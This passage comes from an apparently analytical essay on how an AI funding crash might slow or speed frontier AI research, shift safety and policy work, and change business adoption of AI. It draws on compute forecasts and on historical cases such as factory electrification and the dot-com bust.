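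Growth in computing power would probably slow even without a crash. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to finish, and that investors unsure of their returns will want to see how one project does before paying for the next. If the total stock of computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year instead of tripling, a two-year standstill would leave it at 16% of the level it would have reached, instead of 11%.

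### How much would less computing power delay AI?

The most detailed estimate is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The paper uses a measure called the time horizon from METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

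In their model, time horizon depends on how much compute goes into training and how efficiently the algorithms use it. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute used for experiments. A higher *β* means that new ideas more quickly become harder to find, and a higher *λ* means that extra experiments help more. If compute grows at a steady rate, the algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to it. Given the steady trends since 2019, the growth rate of the time horizon must then also be proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

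Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has versions of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. Larger versions had longer time horizons, and the relationship between compute and time horizon was close to the one the model requires over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The relationship weakened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, though, and two families are not much evidence.

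Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. If the weakening at the top is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

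These projections are for a slowdown, but the same equations give a rough estimate for a crash. Suppose compute for training and experiments stays constant for two years. I use the model's estimate that algorithms now become 3.5 times as efficient each year, and assume that doubling the compute for experiments would double the pace of improvement.

The algorithms would then become about 3.4 times as efficient over the two years, instead of about 12 times. The time horizon would become 1.75 times as long, instead of 11 times as long on the earlier trend. AI would make about six months' worth of progress in two years and end up roughly 18 months behind. If doubling the compute for experiments raised the pace by only 41%, AI would make about seven months' worth of progress.

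The most important assumption is that compute, not labor, limits research. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, or by close to 50% if hiring slowed as well. AI systems that do research could matter much more, because a lab can add more of them without hiring anyone.

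Other models assume that extra compute has less effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes, rather than measures, that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. A lab with a ninth of the compute it would have had would then move at a third of the pace. Cheap chips would also help less, since doubling a lab's compute would speed it up by only 41%.

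### What forecasters expect

Few forecasts of AI progress include a funding crash. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies may sharply cut investment in larger models if revenue disappoints. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. The report doesn't estimate how long the delay would be.

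The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the best-known AI forecasts, deliberately leaves out a crash. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. One of its three forecasters gives a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Allowing for a crash would lower that chance. The project does assume that compute and staff will grow more slowly over time. Its model can now estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, so researchers could probably adapt it to study a crash.

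Writers disagree about how a crash would affect AI progress, partly because they have different crashes in mind. In *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers a 20% fall in the Nasdaq share index lasting six months, which he gives about a 25% chance within a few years. He thinks such a fall would usually have little lasting effect and would "presumably slow down progress slightly". The publication Transformer considers a crash that deters ordinary investors from funding AI at all, and expects it to delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Both views are plausible. A fall in share prices matters little to researchers if companies keep buying chips.

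*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which heavy investment can itself cause a bust. Investment increases supply, supply satisfies demand, and investors pull back until demand recovers. When investment is too high, or innovations spread too quickly between related technologies, the cycles become chaotic. Roman and Bertolotti warn that this could lead to another AI winter, a period of low funding and interest like those of the 1970s and 1980s, and suggest that governments spend more when private investors spend less. The model reproduces the pattern of trading in NFTs, a type of digital collectible, but that is weak evidence about AI, which has many more uses.

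### How a crash could speed up research

The leading lab sets the frontier, so the frontier could advance faster after a crash even if the industry as a whole did less research. Suppose four labs each have 10 units of compute. Three fail, and the fourth takes over all 40 units. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, the surviving lab moves twice as fast as it did before the crash. But if the boom had continued and tripled every lab's compute each year, each would have had 90 units after two years and moved at three times its original pace, faster than the survivor of the crash.

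Researchers would also keep finding better ways to use the chips they have. How much this would help is uncertain, because many past improvements worked best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that developers who kept increasing their compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained far less. Some of the best methods show little benefit in small experiments, so researchers short of compute might not discover them.

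However, this pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If they expected compute to stop growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it, though nobody has tested how much they would find.

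AI agents are the best reason to think that leftover chips could be more useful than leftover fiber. Unused fiber did nothing until somebody had data to send, but the owner of unused chips could use them for research even if customers had disappeared, by running agents that write code, check results and propose experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the supply of computing power for agents increased 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for AI computing capacity in general.

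It is unclear how much AI agents can contribute to research. In an April 2026 survey cited in the AI Futures update, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. A METR study found a speedup of only 4% to 20%, though METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two most capable by its index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

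Even excellent agents would have to wait for some results. If a training run takes three months, 10,000 agents can prepare the next run but can't get the result any sooner. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The future of AI* listed a report concluding that such limits on parallel work could delay very rapid progress even after AI research is fully automated. Agents also need chips, both to run on and for their experiments.

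Another problem with this argument is that if agents could do valuable research on cheap chips, labs would rent those chips and they would not stay idle. Mowshowitz similarly argues that if older chips soon become almost worthless, as some predict, either AI will have turned out to have few uses or labs will be able to expand enormously. Agents would therefore help least in a glut caused by disappointing AI. A crash would be more likely to speed up research if it had another cause, such as a rise in interest rates that bankrupted indebted data center owners while AI kept improving.

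### A sudden jump when funding returns

Some people worry that unusually fast progress would follow a slump. Researchers would keep improving their methods while chips sat idle, and the first lab to raise money again could run the improved methods on the idle chips. AI safety researchers call this kind of unused potential an overhang.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case that shows how capability could stall during a slump and then jump. In this case, capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality beyond the level of compute has no effect. Suppose both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. During the slump, algorithm quality rises to 300 while compute stays at 100, so capability doesn't change. When compute then triples, capability rises ninefold to 90,000. If better algorithms had worked at any scale, capability would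 have tripled during the slump and tripled again when compute grew, reaching the same level more gradually.

Idle chips would make the jump faster because the capacity would already exist. If a lab used 10% of the world's AI chips and another 40% were idle, new funding could give it five times as much compute within months. Building the same capacity would take about two years.

The jump would probably be smaller than this, for two reasons. Researchers may not find methods that work only at large scale until they have the compute to test them. They also have to train a new model to benefit from most improvements. When the AI Futures Project added this training time to its forecasting model, very fast progress became less likely. The jump might only bring AI closer to where it would have been if the boom had continued. It could still be more dangerous than steady progress, because developers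 would have less experience with intermediate models before having to manage much stronger ones.

### Who would keep paying for research?

Frontier labs need a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Labs can pay for some of this from revenue, but a lab that has to stop increasing its spending falls behind where it would have been if the boom had continued, even if it makes no cuts.

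In theory, a downturn is a good time for research because staff have fewer orders to fill, so a company gives up less by having them work on something new. Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested this in "Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment" (2012), using data on French companies from 1993 to 2004. Companies that could borrow easily devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad times. Among companies that had trouble borrowing, particularly in industries that rely on outside money, that share fell sharply in recessions and did not rise as much in recoveries.

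Research can take up a larger share of a company's spending even when the company spends less on it. If a company cuts its spending on buildings and equipment from $90 million to $60 million and its spending on research from $10 million to $9 million, research rises from 10% to 13% of the total.

The dot-com boom is a closer comparison. "Financing Innovation and Growth" (2009), by James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen, found that research at young American high-tech companies depended heavily on their cash flow and on selling new shares, while research at mature ones did not. The effect was large enough that changes in this funding could explain most of the research boom of the 1990s. This suggests that an AI crash would hurt young labs much more than Google or Microsoft. Some of the best research would then depend on whether a large company wanted to take it over.

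Chip development could slow as well, because chip makers pay for new designs largely out of sales. The slowdown would appear late, since designs already under way would still reach the market. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, a dollar would buy more than seven times as much computing after five years, compared with two and a half times as much at 20% a year. Telecom equipment makers cut research after 2000, and chip makers could do the same, although transit prices kept falling after the telecom cuts.

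Losing staff would also slow research. A lab's weights and code can survive its bankruptcy, but much of what its researchers know about failed experiments is probably not written down. Leicht expects this problem to be modest because many AI researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries", and rivals would hire some of the others. The loss of future researchers may be larger, because fewer people would choose AI careers if jobs were scarce.

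### Why debt would make it worse

Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor compared bubbles in shares and housing across 17 countries over about 140 years in "Leveraged Bubbles" (2015). Bubbles that came with a boom in lending were more likely to end in a financial crisis, and the recessions after them were deeper and the recoveries slower. Housing bubbles financed by debt did the most damage. Such a crash cuts off credit to sound businesses, as Janeway warned, and also leads borrowers to cut their spending to pay off debts.

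Debt pays for only part of the AI boom, and corporate bonds are less dangerous than mortgages if the investors holding them can absorb the loss. Transformer notes that ordinary banks don't appear to have the hidden exposure they had in 2008, although one failure could still spread within the AI industry.

The economist Gita Gopinath estimated, in an article cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a stock market crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. She thought the United States was less able to respond than in the past, partly because of its high public debt. If a recession followed, AI companies could lose customers and investors at the same time.

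Even a severe financial crisis doesn't necessarily stop technological progress. Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas found in "Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?" (2014) that American companies in places where banks were in trouble produced fewer and less important patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. But many research-intensive companies were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital, so the overall damage was limited. Frontier AI needs an enormous amount of capital and relies on a few companies, so it resembles the industries that suffered most.

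Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to a crash because it focuses more on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services than on building frontier models. An American crash could therefore help Chinese developers catch up, but they have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

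### Would a crash give safety researchers more time?

A crash that delayed powerful AI by 18 months would give safety researchers more time to study how to control it and governments more time to write rules. But they might not use the time well. Many donors to AI safety have wealth tied to AI shares, so funding for safety research could shrink along with funding for AI. Labs short of cash might also cut safety work that doesn't help them sell products.

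Leicht expects the political effects to be worse than the technical ones. Many people who work on AI policy earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected. After a crash, politicians could conclude that these people were wrong, even if AI was still improving. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would be especially vulnerable because they depend on AI becoming very powerful. He also expects more support for populist measures against AI, which might do little about the largest risks. *What happens if we have another AI winter?* also warns that people could dismiss safety advocates as alarmists and that new policies could be harder to pass for some years.

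*After the AI Crash*, a report by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, argues that a crash could open the way to meaningful reform of the technology industry. Ramzanali, whom Hendrix (2026) interviews in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, wants people to prepare policies in advance instead of rushing them out during a crisis. AI companies would have less money and political influence after a crash, and Perez's account of the 1930s somewhat supports the idea that crashes make reform easier.

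Both sides could be right about different laws. A crash that cost households their savings would create pressure for rules on debt, competition and electricity bills, because the harm would be visible. It would create much less pressure for rules on AI systems more powerful than today's, and slow progress would make those rules seem less urgent. If progress then resumed suddenly, governments could be less prepared despite having had more time. Leicht does see one possible benefit in a small crash, which could separate debates about AI policy from the success of the latest products. He thinks those products hide some of the most serious risks, such as those from models that labs use internally before releasing them.

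## Would people and firms adopt AI faster after a crash?

Even if the best AI models stopped improving after a crash, people could find many more uses for the ones that already exist. Cheaper computing would speed this up only if high prices are holding people back.

### From chip rents to a user's bill

An AI company's prices have to cover much more than chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI's computing costs for paying users, excluding free users and the training of new models, came to about 30% of the revenue those paying users brought in. Halving chip rents would therefore save OpenAI 15 cents per dollar of that revenue. Customers would gain only if OpenAI passed the saving on, and long contracts could leave an AI company paying the old rents for years.

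Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent to check a long contract. The agent uses 2 million tokens at an average of $3 per million, for a bill of $6, of which $1.80 pays for computing. If chip rents halve and the supplier passes on the whole saving, the bill falls to $5.10. But a lawyer still has to spend half an hour checking the result, which costs $50. The total therefore falls only from $56 to $55.10, which is unlikely to persuade a firm that had rejected the agent because of the price.

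The saving matters more when agents do a lot of work for each hour of human checking. In the table, the software job uses 1 billion tokens, and an engineer spends a day on the result.

| | Checking a contract | Large software job |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill | $6 | $3,000 |
| Human checking | $50 | $800 |
| Saving if chip rents halve and computing is 30% of the AI bill | $0.90 (1.6% of the total) | $450 (12%) |
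| Saving if computing is 60% of the AI bill | $1.80 (3.2%) | $900 (24%) |

Even the larger savings are small compared with the price falls during the boom. The price of ChatGPT-level AI fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, which is equivalent to a 15% drop about every three weeks. If prices only halved each year, a 15% drop would take about three months. A crash that slowed the improvement of chips and software could therefore soon cost users more than cheap chip rents had saved them.

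### What stops firms from using AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. But Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms used it. The gap is probably partly because most American businesses are tiny, and the Census figure gives each the same weight as a large company. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same Census survey, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

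Many firms that use AI don't use it much. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

Firms that stay away from AI mostly give reasons other than price. In the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the most common reason for not planning to adopt AI is that it doesn't apply to the business, followed by not knowing what it can do. Mousicos (2026), in *Data Security and Lack of Trust Among Top AI Concerns*, reports that 82% of small-business owners in one survey had run into barriers to investing in AI. Halving the price wouldn't ease a clinic's worries about leaking patients' records or being legally liable for the AI's mistakes.

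Hale (2026), in *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier*, describes a survey of firms that want to use AI more widely. Bosses named budget more often than any other obstacle, but most said more money alone wouldn't solve the problem. They had more trouble with data and misaligned priorities. An AI budget also has to cover staff, training and connections to older software, none of which gets cheaper when chip rents fall.

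About 20% of respondents to McKinsey's annual survey said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their organization's use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). That share may understate how much price matters, because a firm that has never considered running a thousand agents won't report that it couldn't afford them.

Price and usefulness are also hard to separate. Odlyzko inferred from Americans' sensitivity to the price of broadband that they didn't yet see much use for it. If it were cheap enough, he argued, they would buy it just to make email a little faster. Cheap AI could likewise attract people who gain little from it at first, and some of them would probably find better uses later.

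### Agents use far more computing

An employee who asks a chatbot ten questions a day might use 20,000 tokens, which cost 6 cents at $3 per million. An agent that works all day, rereading files and checking its results, might use 50 million tokens and cost $150. Employers won't notice 6 cents a day, but $150 is more than some workers earn in that time.

Large organizations are moving toward this heavier use. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. A fall in the price of computing makes building software cheaper for these organizations relative to buying it.

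Rationing may affect adoption as much as price does. When capacity is short, AI companies limit how much each subscriber can use. Anthropic, for example, introduced weekly limits in August 2025 after some subscribers ran its coding tool around the clock. If a crash left chips idle, suppliers could relax such limits, and heavy users would get more work done at the same price.

Cheap computing after a crash would therefore probably do more for firms that already use agents than for firms that don't use AI, and it would do little for businesses that see no use for AI. The effect could still be large, because heavy users' share of computing is much larger than their share of users.

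### Why factories took decades to use electricity well

The economist Paul David used the electric motor to explain why a valuable technology can take decades to raise productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. At first many owners added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor.

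Factories then no longer needed heavy shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that getting more output from the same workers and equipment mattered more than saving energy.

American factories took decades to switch to electric motors. Figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* imply that electric motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1899, 39% in 1914, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labor and capital, grew less than 1% a year for about three decades before the 1920s, then more than 5% a year during the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main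 industry groups.

The price of electricity fell substantially relative to other prices after 1914–1917, which helped adoption. But David and Wright attribute most of the earlier delay to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing.

Suppose an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric one would do the same work for $75,000 a year but would cost $400,000 to build. If the owner borrows at 10%, the new factory costs $115,000 a year including interest, so the owner keeps the old one. Cheaper electricity that saves another $5,000 a year doesn't change the decision. But if the interest rate falls to 6%, the new factory costs $99,000 a year even without that saving, so it is barely worth building.

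David and Wright therefore give some of the credit to the good investment climate of the 1920s. They also credit higher wages. After mass immigration from Europe ended, wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices than they had been a decade earlier. A crash that made borrowing harder and pushed wages down would have weakened both.

Factories had done most of their switching to electric motors by 1929, three years before Samuel Insull's power companies collapsed, so they were not using what a crash had left behind.

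Many firms now seem to be adding AI without changing how they work, as factories once attached electric motors to their old shafts. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's profits, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% reported a large effect, and their organizations were more likely to have redesigned how they work. In North Carolina, most businesses that use AI have made no operational changes to support it.

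Reorganizing an office around AI should be faster than rebuilding a factory, since it doesn't usually need a new building and AI agents can do some of the work. But if it takes even ten years, most of the chips left over from a crash would be obsolete before firms had learned to use AI well.

### The productivity boom after the dot-com crash

The years after 2000 appear to better support the idea that a crash helps. American companies cut their spending on information technology (IT), but productivity growth rose, even though many economists had expected it to slow. The table uses estimates from *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007).

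| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, per year | 1.47% | 2.51% | 2.86% |
| Percentage points from making and using IT | 0.74 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Percentage points from everything else | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.74 |

One explanation is that firms were still learning to use what they had bought in the 1990s. A company that buys computers also has to train its staff and redesign their work. Official statistics mostly didn't count this training and redesign as investment, which can make productivity look too low during the changes and too high afterwards.

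Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them spend one year redesigning how the company works, so recorded output falls to $9 million. The next year those ten return to production, and the new methods raise output to $10.5 million. Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 17%, although the company is only 5% more productive than at the start.

Oliner and colleagues estimated this hidden investment and added it to the country's output. With it included, productivity grew 2.95% a year in 1995–2000 and 2.43% a year in 2000–06, so growth slowed after the crash. They had to infer most of the hidden investment from IT spending, which makes the exact figures doubtful. But in a separate estimate based on more direct evidence, this investment also grew much more slowly after 2000.

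They also looked for delayed benefits in 60 industries. The industries that relied most on IT in 1995 had larger increases in productivity growth over the following decade. But those that relied most on it in 2000 did no better than others after the crash, which is evidence against delayed benefits from late-1990s spending.

Basu and Fernald's *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology* is more favorable. It found that industries that had added IT quickly in the 1990s tended to have larger productivity gains in the 2000s. Basu and Fernald measured output relative to all inputs, while Oliner and colleagues measured it relative to hours worked, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The industry data are also noisy. In a comment published with the 2007 paper, the economist Martin Baily notes that many industries sped up after 1995 and then slowed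 after 2000, or did the reverse.

Cost-cutting probably explains some of the productivity gains after 2000. Oliner and colleagues split industries into two halves by how much profits had fallen as a share of output between 1997 and 2001. From 2001 to 2004, productivity grew about 3 percentage points a year faster in the half with the larger falls, while hours worked grew about 2 points a year more slowly. A crash can therefore push companies to become more efficient, but they can't repeat the same cuts every year.

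There is less evidence that cheap leftovers from the crash caused the gains. The companies that learned to use their computers in 2002 had mostly bought them at full price in the 1990s, and they didn't need anyone to go bankrupt to learn. Growth in communications equipment contributed only 0.14 percentage points a year after 2000, about the same as before. This doesn't rule out a benefit from the fiber glut, because traffic that filled idle cable would appear under "everything else". But the glut would have had to affect a very large part of the economy to explain an increase of more than a full percentage point in that category.

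The productivity boom didn't last, and growth fell to 2.1% in 2005 and 1.6% in 2006. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh still expected about 2.5% a year over the following decade, but Wang and Pearson, in *Productivity in the Slow Lane?*, found a slowdown across many industries. Oliner and colleagues had warned that weak investment in training and reorganization after the crash might reduce later growth. The slowdown fits that warning, though it could have had other causes.

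If the gains after a crash come from earlier spending on reorganization, the timing of an AI crash matters a lot. American firms had spent five years or more installing computers and changing how they worked before the crash of 2000. Most firms have done much less of this with AI, so a crash now would leave them less to build on.

### What a crash would take away

Customers could have less money to spend just as computing became cheaper. Recessions after debt-financed bubbles tend to be deep. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of only 1.4% over three years, so a firm whose sales had just fallen by 5% would probably have more urgent concerns than adopting AI.

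A company with a tighter budget might adopt an AI customer service agent sooner if the agent cut costs within a few months, but it would be more likely to postpone a reorganization that costs money this year and takes three years to pay off. Adoption could therefore rise after a crash even as firms delayed the reorganizations that produce the largest gains.

Some prices might go up after a crash. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them more than expected. Investors can cover such losses during a boom, but a supplier that can't raise money has to charge more or offer less.

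Suppose a subscription sells for $20 a month, and each heavy user costs the supplier $25 a month in computing and $5 in everything else. If chip rents fall by half, the total cost drops to $17.50 and the supplier can keep the price at $20. If rents fall by only 20%, the total cost is $25, so the supplier has to raise the price or set stricter limits. Rents would have to fall by 40% for these users to keep the same price and limits. Customers who pay per token are less exposed, since they already pay more when they use more.

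Losing a supplier can cost a company far more than cheaper computing saves. Suppose a small company pays $20,000 a year for an AI service and has spent $50,000 connecting it to its records and testing it. If the supplier fails and the company has to redo half of that work, it spends another $25,000. A 15% cut in the yearly bill saves $3,000, so the company would need more than eight years to recover that. Standard connections and open-weight models would make switching easier, but the company would still have to test the replacement.

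A loss of confidence would probably affect new users more than existing ones. Home broadband kept spreading through the telecom crash, so people don't necessarily give up a useful service because its investors are losing money. But many firms that haven't adopted AI have managers who don't know what it can do or don't trust it. These managers have little experience of AI to weigh against news of bankruptcies, so a crash could easily persuade them to wait.
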